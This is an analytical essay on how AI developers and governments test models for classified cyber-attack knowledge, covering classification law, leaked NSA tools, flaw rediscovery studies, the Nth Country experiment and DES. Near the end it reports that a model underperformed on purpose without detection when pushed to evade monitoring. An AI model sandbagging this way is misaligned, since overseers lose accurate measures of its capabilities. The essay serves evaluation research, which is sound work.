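# Testing AI Models for Cyber-Weapons Knowledge That Is Classified

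## What makes cyber-attack knowledge secret, and what it means to test a model for it

AI developers and governments test large AI models, usually before release, to learn whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyber attack. Most testers use public material, such as published software flaws, practice challenges and methods that security professionals teach one another. But governments also carry out cyber attacks, and they classify some of what they know about doing so, which means they formally designate it secret and share it only with people they have approved. Testers without that approval cannot write questions about this knowledge and may not recognise it in a model's answer.

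Suppose a tester at a university asks a model how to break into a common make of office router without the password, and the model gives confident, specific instructions. The method may be wrong, it may be right but already published, or it may match one that an intelligence agency discovered years ago and still uses. The tester can buy the router to check whether the method works, and she can search public records of software flaws. The world's largest scheme for disclosing such flaws, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, had 327,000 records by April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). If the method works and the search finds nothing, she still cannot tell whether the model has come up with something nobody knew or something a government knows and hides. An agency that recognised the method could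 not tell her so without giving the secret away.

### Testing what a model can do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between whether a model has a dangerous ability and whether it tends to use that ability harmfully. A capability evaluation tests only the ability. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, so developers often run some of their cyber tests before they add safeguards. The paper's category of cyber-offence covers finding flaws in systems, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading the people and software watching for intruders.

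The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes benchmarks that ask questions from benchmarks that set practical tasks. A knowledge test asks the model for facts or plans and grades them against an answer key, which here means whatever the evaluator has to know to choose the questions and tell right answers from wrong ones. An execution test has the model act on a computer system and grades it by whether the action succeeded. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, the model has to break into a prepared machine or solve a similar security puzzle. In a cyber range, it has to work its way through a whole simulated network. Red-teaming is a less structured method in which security experts probe the model as an adversary would, following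 promising leads to find out what harm it could do or allow.

Secrecy most obviously affects knowledge tests, because testers without access to the secret have no answer key. Execution tests avoid only part of this problem. Testers can see whether an attack worked on the target machine, but someone must still decide which machine to build and which weakness to leave in it, then judge how much a success matters. Testers without access to the secret material can instead use a proxy test, an unclassified test meant to predict how the model would do on that material. How accurate those predictions are is an empirical question.

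Some developers' danger levels depend on whether a model's attack strategies are new. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, OpenAI's highest cyber level covers a model that can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", and Microsoft's has similar wording. An outside evaluator, who works for neither the developer nor the government and has no access to classified information, can check novelty only against the public record. A strategy that looks new to her may be routine at an intelligence agency. This is less of a problem at lower danger levels. Most of the developers' thresholds concern help to people with little skill, and a well-documented public method may be dangerous enough in a novice's hands. The Frontier Model Forum observed that the frameworks generally set no threshold for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, for whom secret knowledge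 would probably matter most.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

The general US rules on secrecy come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only after determining that its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe that damage. Information is classified "Confidential" if its disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" if it could cause serious damage, and "Top Secret" if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. An official with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy must not classify the information at all.

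To read classified information, a person must hold a security clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. A clearance is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that the person may be trusted with classified information. The order defines need to know as a determination, made inside the executive branch, that the person requires specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself entitle its holder to read any particular file. A tester who works purely for herself or for a university will also have trouble qualifying, even with a spotless background, because she is not performing or assisting in a governmental function.

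A few senior officials may restrict classified information further by setting up a special access programme, a closed group with stricter rules than the classification level alone would require. They must first find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal criteria will not protect it. The order limits these programmes, which insiders call compartments, to a "reasonably small" number of people. If a cyber tool is in one, most people with a Top Secret clearance have no access to it.

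A cleared evaluator is therefore usefully described as a person who tests AI models and has both a clearance and access to the relevant secrets. Someone with only the clearance is not much better placed to test a model for secret knowledge than the tester with her router.

### The kinds of cyber knowledge that governments hold back

The order lists the subjects that officials may classify, and several of them cover cyber attack: military operations, intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. The list doesn't show how much officials actually classify, and public evidence of that is much better for some kinds of knowledge than for others.

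Undisclosed software flaws are the best-known kind of secret cyber-attack knowledge. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) describes the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about and for which no patch exists. The value of such a flaw depends on secrecy, because once the maker learns of it and issues a patch, the flaw works only against people who have not installed the patch.

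Using a flaw takes more than knowing about it. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the flaw, and an implant is software that an intruder leaves on a machine to keep access or collect data. Real examples became public in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools and exploits belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects US signals intelligence. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described the material as top secret.

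Another kind of knowledge concerns particular targets, such as how one ministry has laid out its network, which supplier connects to it, and which old machine nobody has replaced. It may be decisive in an attack on that ministry even if it is useless anywhere else. A general test of hacking skill would not show whether a model has it.

In code-breaking, by contrast, an agency's discovery of a weakness in a widely used cipher may threaten every system that relies on the cipher. The discovery is valuable only until users learn of it and switch ciphers. The order explicitly lists cryptology as a subject for classification.

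The last kind is operators' habits for avoiding detection, such as when they act, what ordinary traffic they imitate and what traces they remove. A defender who learned these habits could watch for them and could also recognise past intrusions in old records that had gone unnoticed. Knowledge of these habits is harder to test for, because a model's answer may be sensible as general advice while the evaluator cannot check whether it matches what a real service does.

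A secret technique is a method or fact of any of these kinds that a government knows and keeps classified. "Secret" here describes a legal status, which a leak does not automatically change under the Obama administration's order, even when anyone can download the leaked material. The possible explanations of the router answer therefore overlap, because a method can be on the public internet and still be classified. Finding the answer on a website shows a tester that her model could have picked it up there, but not that the government regards it as open.

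The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if combining them reveals a further connection that meets the standard for secrecy. A government team could therefore write test questions entirely from public sources and still have to keep the list secret, because the choice of questions shows which public facts the team thinks are important.

### Who has to own a secret

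Whether a model's output can itself be classified depends on the body of law, and here cyber and nuclear knowledge part company.

Under Executive Order 13526, an official may classify information only if the US government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A flaw that a private company finds with its own model on its own computers does not meet this condition merely because it is dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had allegedly discovered thousands of previously unidentified flaws in testing, and that it had linked several in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, into a route from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine. Those findings did not become state secrets when the model produced them. Some may well match flaws that an agency already has on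 record. On the order's wording, the agency's record would stay classified without making the company's independent discovery classified, even if both described the same error.

Information produced "for" the government can be classified, so the results of a test that an agency commissions are in a different position from the results of the same test run privately. This applies most strongly to tests the government runs itself, such as the classified cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). Contractors and government grant holders who originate information they believe requires classification must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. This rule could plausibly apply to an AI developer with a government contract, at least for work done under the contract.

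Information about nuclear weapons falls under a statute instead, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and Executive Order 13526 expressly leaves it there. The Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who owns the data, and lawyers call such data "born secret" because nobody has to classify it first.

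A model that produces a correct and still-protected detail of a weapon's design may therefore have produced Restricted Data, even if it worked the detail out from physics textbooks and no official has read the answer. No court has made a final ruling on how far the government can enforce this against private people who rely on open sources. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb and won a preliminary injunction, but it dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The legal risk still affects how people test models. A private laboratory can ask its model for new software flaws and keep the results on its own servers, but it would be unwise to do the same with bomb designs. This is part of why Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy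 responsible for US nuclear weapons, to test its models for nuclear knowledge.

The cyber rule is the more permissive of the two for an outside evaluator, because it leaves her free to look. It is also in a way the less informative, because she cannot infer anything about the government's holdings from the fact that nobody has stopped her.

### How a government decides to keep or disclose a flaw

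When US agencies learn of a new flaw, they can tell the maker, who will repair it for everybody, including the government's adversaries, or keep it for their own operations, which leaves everybody exposed, including US citizens. Healey and Daniel recall that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to disclose them.

The US government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake. Its charter (United States Government, 2017) covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. A review board of agency representatives weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations against considerations such as how widely people use the product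 and how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Outsiders can read these criteria, but the list of flaws the government keeps is secret.

AI models strain this arrangement because they let private companies outside it find many flaws. Healey and Daniel argue that the United States must change how it decides which flaws to retain, because AI will soon find so many. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes "Gold Eagle", a new clearinghouse set up under Executive Order 14409, where companies can voluntarily report flaws that their models discover. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War manage the clearinghouse, which checks the reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws on for repair.

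The answer key can therefore go out of date. When an agency discloses a flaw it had kept secret, or a company independently finds and reports the same flaw, a question about it no longer tests for secret knowledge, because anyone can look up the answer. A cleared evaluator can see this happen and replace the question, but an outside evaluator sees only a new record in the public catalogue, which doesn't show whether a government had known about the flaw for years.

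## How secret knowledge can turn up in a model trained on public data

Developers train large language models mostly on text and code from the public web, which should contain no classified information. A model can still end up with some. Its training data may include leaked secrets, it may combine public facts into something a government would classify, or it may independently discover something an agency discovered earlier. A tester who suspects a leak can search for the public copy, but there may be no copy if the model made the discovery itself.

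### Leaked tools and documents

The NSA material that the Shadow Brokers released in 2016 and 2017 included working code, which other attackers soon used. One of the leaked flaws enabled WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files on computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded payment, as Herr, Schneier and Morris observed in *Taking Stock* (2017), a Harvard study of how often separate people find the same flaw. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection made up mainly of internal CIA documents about hacking tools, and said it was holding back the working weapons. A language model can learn from both leaked code and documents that explain it.

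After a release like this, security companies and hobbyists copy the files, take them apart, and publish analyses, detection rules and rewritten versions. The original files are probably a small part of the related material that a web crawl later collects. Large models have very likely trained on material derived from both leaks, but developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to measure how much.

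Leaked files usually remain classified, so some of a developer's training data may be classified too. This can also make testing harder for the government. In December 2010, after WikiLeaks published State Department cables, the White House budget office told federal employees and contractors not to open documents marked classified on unclassified government systems without authorisation, even if the documents were already widely available online. A cleared evaluator may therefore need special permission to open a publicly available leaked file and compare it with a model's answer.

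An outside evaluator usually faces no such instruction, and leaked tools are probably her only source of real secret techniques to check a model's answers against. They make a poor test because the flaws they exploit are old, vendors have patched most of them, and so many people have written about the famous ones that a correct answer may show only that the model was trained on news coverage. A model's recall of leaked techniques is therefore weak evidence about whether it knows techniques that never leaked. The leaked knowledge can still be harmful because, as Herr and colleagues point out, users and organisations often put off installing patches for months or longer.

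### Assembling a secret from public pieces

Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items, so a model could in principle produce secret information without training on any secret text. The best evidence of how far people can get by combining public information concerns nuclear weapons. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed weapons for the US government, began testing whether a few capable physicists with no weapons background could design a bomb from published sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb.

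*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) lists the operating rules. The participants had to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield". They could use any unclassified source they could find and had to avoid classified information. If they needed computing or the result of an experiment, they sent a committee a written request that stated the problem exactly. They were also told to assume that any material could take any shape, which removed manufacturing and procurement from the exercise. The committee answered only in writing. Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who coordinated the technical questions, later explained that this was because of the danger of "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", as quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

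David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both new PhDs, started half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the physicists didn't submit their full report until December 1966. The experiment formally ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. The work took three person-years in total.

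Livermore told officials that the experiment had succeeded. Frank told Dobson that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", and Dobson recalled that its force would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. Fulton, a State Department official who arranged a briefing, called the design workable in *Briefing on Nth Country Study*. But two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were more critical in a critique they wrote for Frank's report. They used computer codes the designers did not have, and their results differed from some of the designers' numbers. They also thought the designers' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Government redactions hide how large the differences were.

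The result has other limits. The physicists worked on paper, and a real country's major expense would have been producing the nuclear material. According to the National Security Archive, Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, and placed these three in the top quarter of US physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory. Dobson and Selden kept a record of possible leaks, which includes the day a secretary rushed around collecting seminar notices that had gone out before anyone declassified them. They learned from the fuss that the seminar's subject was important.

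For language models, how the three physicists spent their time matters more than their success. Much of their work was calculation rather than looking up the pieces and putting them together, and they repeatedly underestimated how long it would take to understand the problem. In the later briefings, Frank argued against the popular belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. On this account, a model that had memorised the whole open literature would still have most of the work to do.

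Piecing together secret knowledge from public sources is probably easier for cyber attack than for bomb design. Dobson and Selden had to wait for insiders to tell them whether their design would work. Someone who combines published ideas into a new method of attack can often test it on a copy of the target software and adjust it when it fails, and so can a model with access to a computer. Testing helps less with knowledge of a particular target. A model might infer something about a ministry's network from tender notices and job advertisements, but it would have no copy of the network on which to check the inference. The experiment also tested only three physicists in the 1960s, so it gives no success rate that would apply to a model.

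### Finding what an agency has already found

Two people who examine the same program may independently find the same flaw. Researchers call this rediscovery, or a collision, and in 2017 two groups tried to measure how often it happens.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, examined 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. RAND had unusual access to the exploits, which came from the private stock of a group the study does not name. Some of the group's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Another 20 to 30 exploits were left out because they were too sensitive to share. Three analysts searched public records for each flaw to see whether and when anyone else had disclosed it.

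Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, measured from when the group discovered the flaw to when someone else publicly disclosed it. About a quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the stock in the median 90-day period, 5.76% in the median year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

These numbers are not fully consistent. If outsiders found flaws at a steady rate, an average life of 6.9 years would imply that they found about 13.5% of them each year, more than twice the figure Ablon and Bogart reported. Their yearly figure is a median over years that differed widely, which may explain part of the gap. Only 127 of the exploits had dates complete enough for the calculations, so the results are less precise than the decimals suggest.

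Herr and colleagues used public and company records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. It ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android, except for OpenSSL, where it was 3.5% but based on very few cases. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

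The first version of this study put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% a year, according to The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier (2017) corrected both points in *What You See Is What You Get*. Some of the Chrome "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports from one person. The paper called the claim about the government's secret flaws "at best, a thought experiment", because there is no public description of the flaws an agency would want.

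The two studies differ mainly because they sampled different flaws. RAND studied flaws that skilled people had chosen to turn into exploits and keep, about 60% of them in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source products that attract many researchers, partly because the makers pay for reports. Their data cannot include a flaw that only an agency ever finds, so their rate is probably too high for secret flaws.

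RAND's method has the opposite weakness. It registered a collision only when the flaw became public, so it would have counted a flaw as undiscovered even if a foreign intelligence service had secretly found it too. Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how much rival governments' stocks of flaws overlap, but had to use public discoveries as a stand-in, which they call a weak assumption. The Shadow Brokers leak exposed part of a real agency's stock. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had previously found and used one of five serious flaws in the leak. They warn against treating that as a 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of the stock leaked.

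Both datasets predate models that find flaws at scale, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which has reportedly found thousands. More searching should lead to more rediscovery, especially when many people use the same tool. Herr and colleagues count it as rediscovery when two parties find the same flaw with the same automated tester, and by that standard it would also count when two customers find the same flaw by running the same model over the same code.

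The overlap between the flaws a model finds and those an agency keeps secret depends heavily on how many flaws exist. Suppose a set of popular programs contains 100,000 usable flaws, an agency holds 100 of them, and a model finds 5,000 at random. On average, the model will find five of the agency's flaws. If the programs contain only 10,000 flaws, the average rises to 50. These numbers are invented, although 100 is within the range of 50 to 250 that Herr and Schneier took from an outside estimate of the NSA's stock. Real searches are not random. Everyone tends to find the easy flaws first, which raises the overlap, but an agency may prefer to keep the hard ones, which lowers it. If a model finds thousands of new flaws, an agency probably already held some of them in secret, but an outside evaluator cannot tell how many from the model's results alone.

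### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The NSA called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and future quantum computers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten* describes an NSA advisory saying that operators should isolate and monitor systems they could not fix immediately.

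In a calmer joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The agencies reached this assessment with the technology companies involved, The Paypers reported, but named no affected system and gave no specific timetable for upgrades. An official also declined to say which companies had made the disclosures, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

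A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the cryptographic findings Anthropic had published two days earlier. Those findings were theoretical, and Anthropic said nobody could currently use them in a practical attack. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", but said he could not give all the details yet.

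This is the strongest public sign so far that AI companies can come upon the kind of knowledge that code-breaking agencies keep secret, but it is thin evidence that a model independently discovered a secret technique. It is unclear from the statements how much of the work the models did and how much their users did, or whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. Hindustan Times called them "previously unknown", but the NSA may have known of them, as it knew of differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, well before academics published it. If the agency did learn something new in 2026, the companies briefly held a secret that the government lacked; otherwise, they had rediscovered one it already held.

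### What withholding training data could block

A developer might try to remove secret knowledge from the training data. This would work best against leaks. The code names of the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7 tools are public, so an engineer without a clearance could search for them and delete the files that contain them. Rewritten versions that omit the names would be harder to catch, and she would have to decide whether to keep the analyses that defenders rely on. She would also miss any leak that nobody had yet identified as one. If the finished model can search the web, it may find the deleted material there.

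Filtering does less to stop a model from assembling secret knowledge out of public pieces, since the pieces are ordinary and useful. The Livermore physicists relied on published work about explosives, shock waves and reactors, and no developer could remove these fields without making the model worse at legitimate science. Removing texts that already put the pieces together is more practical and would at least slow an attacker down, but someone has to identify those texts. When the Department of Energy released the Livermore reports, according to the National Security Archive, its reviewers withheld the bibliography of public sources, evidently because the selection would help a bomb designer. A government that gave developers a complete list of texts to delete would reveal the same kind of secret.

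Filtering training data can do very little to stop a model from discovering secret knowledge independently. A software flaw is in the program whether or not anyone has written about it, and a model finds it with the same general skill it uses to repair code. Keeping the program out of the training data would not help much, because a user can give the program to the finished model and ask it to look for flaws. Many ciphers are just as exposed, since their designers publish them so that other people will look for weaknesses.

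## What an evaluator without access cannot measure

Filtering the training data cannot reliably keep secret techniques out of a model, so somebody has to test the finished model for them. An outside evaluator can fail at this in three ways. She may not know what to ask, she may ask the right question but be unable to grade the answer, or she may know the answer is correct but not how much it would help an attacker. It would be a mistake to treat all three as a single lack of access, because a remedy for one can leave the other two unchanged.

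### Asking, grading and judging what an answer is worth

Suppose an agency has secretly found a serious flaw in a popular backup program. An outside evaluator might ask a model about backup programs, but she has thousands of other products to cover and no reason to examine this one closely. If she never asks about the flaw, her results will be the same whether or not the model knows about it. Open-ended red-teaming helps a little, since she can follow up on promising answers, but she still has to recognise them, and the most important one may look like a routine remark about file formats.

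Suppose the evaluator happens to ask the right question and gets a page of confident detail. If the answer describes a method of attacking a backup program, she can install the program and try it. If the answer is about the layout of a foreign ministry's network, or the traces a particular intelligence service removes, she can only check whether it is consistent and fits the public record, and language models often produce wrong answers that pass both checks. Graders who have the relevant knowledge do much better. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the safety report for a model released in January 2025, seven biology experts spent a week using the model to answer long questions. They found it useful, but because they knew the biology, they could see that it sometimes gave incorrect details.

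Even a correct grade doesn't show how much the answer would help attackers, which depends on what they already have and what the answer would let them reach. The agency may know that a rival service has used the backup flaw for years, so the answer would give that rival nothing new. Or it may know that a neglected copy of the program runs in a power company's control room, which makes the flaw matter far more than an outsider would guess.

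### A missing step and a missing shortcut

Gaps in an evaluator's knowledge can make her overestimate the danger as well as underestimate it. Suppose the public literature describes an attack in four steps, and the model completes each step in 90% of attempts. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next, she can multiply the probabilities to get 0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%. But suppose the attack also needs a fifth step, which a government keeps secret. If the model completes that step with probability *s*, its true chance of completing the attack is 0.656 × *s*. That is 59% if the model completes the secret step nine times in ten, less than 7% if it completes it one time in ten, and zero if it can't complete it at all, but the evaluator reports 66% in every case.

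An evaluator without access can also underestimate a model's chance of success. Suppose the public route has five steps and the model completes each one half the time. The evaluator computes 0.5⁵, about 3%, and may find that reassuring. But if a secret route has only two steps, and the model also completes each of those half the time, its chance by that route is 25%, eight times the evaluator's estimate.

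The steps in a real attack are rarely independent. A model that reads unfamiliar code well will tend to do well at every step that requires that skill, and one that misunderstands the target at the start may fail at every later step. The table shows how much this dependence could matter, and what happens if the attacker gets three independent tries at each step.

| Route | Independent steps, one try | Possible range under any dependence, one try | Independent steps, three tries each |
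|---|---|---|---|
| Four public steps at 90% | 66% | 60% to 90% | over 99% |
| Five public steps at 50% | 3% | 0% to 50% | 51% |
| Two secret steps at 50% | 25% | 0% to 50% | 77% |

The shortcut's advantage can disappear if the steps are likely enough to succeed or fail together. If the model gets every step right in half its attempts and every step wrong in the other half, a two-step path and a five-step path both succeed half the time. Retries also narrow the gap, though in a real attack the failures might alert a defender, and retries don't help with a step the model can't do.

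Under any pattern of dependence, leaving out a required step can never make the evaluator's estimate too low, and leaving out a route can never make it too high, at least if the attacker picks the better route. Since she doesn't know which she is missing, and could easily be missing both, she can't tell whether to raise or lower her estimate.

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* gives a public example of models failing an attack because of one step. OpenAI tested them on a cyber range that imitated a small online retailer's network, with a planned attack route of five steps. It ran 30 trials in each of three conditions: with only the goal, with a rough plan, and with part of a working solution in code. No model finished the attack unaided or with the plan. Given the plan, o3 and o4-mini got stuck where they had to run their own code on the web server. Given the partial solution, they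 got past that point and finished fairly reliably. An evaluator who had tested the other steps and assumed the models could do this one would have rated them much too highly. An evaluator who relied on the unaided score of zero would have underestimated how useful they were to an attacker who already knew how to do that step.

### The cipher that outsiders could not judge

Cryptography has a historical example of all three failures. An IBM team designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA. The US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round passes the data through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. Anyone could read the tables, but IBM did not publish its reasons for choosing their entries.

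*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally gave the reasons for the S-boxes' design. Don Coppersmith, who had helped design them, wrote that the IBM team knew by 1974 of the attack that academics later named differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has them encrypted, and predicts how the difference will change from round to round. Both messages are encrypted with the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference as it enters each S-box. Some differences come out of an S-box more often than others, so with enough pairs the attacker can spot a likely pattern and deduce parts of the key.

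IBM chose tables that made every such pattern improbable. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers, which would have weakened the US lead in cryptography.

Coppersmith's argument for the strength of DES multiplies probabilities, much like the evaluator's calculation above. Under IBM's rules, each S-box that a difference passes through multiplies the probability of the attacker's pattern by at most a quarter, so *n* S-boxes reduce it to at most (1/4)ⁿ. He conceded that these events are dependent, but said that treating them as independent did not materially affect the outcome. He was in a good position to judge because he knew how the attack worked.

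Outside cryptographers were not told why IBM had designed DES as it did. They worked out several of IBM's rules from the published tables, but many people suspected that the silence about the design concealed a "trap door", or hidden weakness. One of IBM's rules was that when two inputs to an S-box differ in one bit, the outputs should differ in at least two. An outsider who was told this rule in 1980 would have had little reason to ask about it. She could have checked that DES obeyed it, but she could not have confirmed that it defended against a real attack or known how many other ciphers that attack threatened.

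Academics rediscovered the technique in stages from the late 1980s, and *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, by Biham and Shamir, described it around 1990. They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Their later attack on the full 16 rounds needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, by the estimate that Coppersmith quoted. This is far fewer than the 7.2 × 10¹⁶ possible keys, but the attacker would have to get the target's machine to encrypt all of those messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. According to an encyclopaedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library, the S-boxes resisted the attack much better than random tables would have, which eased some of the suspicion.

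So outsiders had worried too much about the S-boxes and probably too little about some other ciphers, such as FEAL, a design from the Japanese company NTT that was among the first targets of published attacks of this kind.

The suspicion had some basis, though. According to the same encyclopaedia article, the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Outsiders could easily calculate how much the shorter key weakened DES against a public attack, because each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. They could not measure how the tables strengthened it against a secret attack. Coppersmith was also defending his own work, and his explanation can only cover the attacks he knew about. But Biham and Shamir's independent results make his account of this attack much more credible.

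### What OpenAI has said about testing without secrets

OpenAI has admitted to the same kind of limitation in its nuclear tests. In the o3-mini card, it said that it had used no US classified information or Restricted Data, that this "limits our ability to assess certain steps" in developing a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy. It repeated this the following month in its *Deep research system card*, and again in its GPT-4.5 card, where it added that nuclear material and the facilities to make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide (OpenAI, 2025). In all three cards, OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help to develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but warned that this judgement covered only what it could test.

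The tests included 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones that required expert knowledge, all written by one nuclear security fellow at MIT. For o3-mini, OpenAI also had ten experts hold 123 conversations with a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse. They rated 61 of the conversations low risk, 54 medium and eight high, and further expert reviews then downgraded all eight. The reviewers may well have been right, but if one of those conversations had contained a correct and still-protected detail of a weapon's design, a review without classified information could not have confirmed it.

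OpenAI also regularly describes its test results as likely lower bounds on what a model can do, because the model might do better with better tools or prompting. This is reasonable for the tasks it tests, but the results may not be a lower bound on the model's ability to complete a whole weapons project, since that may depend on secret steps at which the model would fail.

OpenAI's beta framework had included nuclear weapons among the risks it tracked. In April 2025, the updated *Preparedness Framework* moved them to a list of "research categories", along with other abilities that did not meet its criteria for tracking. One criterion is that OpenAI can measure the ability with tests that closely follow the potential for harm. OpenAI did not say which criterion nuclear weapons failed, but it was plausibly this one. It said that it might strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government,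 "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". The card for o3 and o4-mini, the first under the new framework, covers three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The cybersecurity sections of the o3-mini and GPT-4.5 cards contain no similar admission, even though those tests did not draw on secret techniques either. The omission probably mattered little at the time. GPT-4.5 solved only 2% of the professional-level hacking challenges in OpenAI's public set, even with 12 attempts at each, and a model that does so badly on public problems is unlikely to help much with secret ones. The omission matters more for a model that solves nearly all the public tests.

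### When running the attack is enough

The strongest counterargument is that evaluators can test much of a model's cyber-attack ability without a classified answer key, by running its exploits to see whether they work.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) makes a good case for testing without classified access. OpenAI used benchmarks and expert-led assessments to conclude that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached "Critical", its highest cyber danger level. The announcement mentions no classified test, though it would not necessarily disclose one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two zero-day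 flaws. In separate assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI did not need classified information to confirm that these attacks worked.

Execution tests largely solve the grading problem for flaws and exploits in software that a tester can run. They help less with other kinds of secret knowledge, such as the layout of a ministry's network. An evaluator without access can test whether a model avoids detection, but only against the detection tools she has. The security company Pattern Labs ran such tests for OpenAI, and o3 succeeded at 51% of its evasion challenges on average. Even in its own test range, OpenAI had trouble confirming some intermediate steps automatically and left them out of its analysis.

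A failed execution test proves less than a successful one, because the model may have lacked the right tools or held back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection in tests that deliberately pushed it to evade monitoring.

Execution tests also make it less important for the tester to know what to ask. If she gives a model a target and a goal, the model can find a route she never thought of, as Astra did with its two extra flaws. But she still has to choose the target. OpenAI designed its imitation retailer around attack patterns that were already public, and a model that knew a secret way into another kind of system could not have used it there. A tester can add more targets, but without access she cannot know which of the missing ones matter most.

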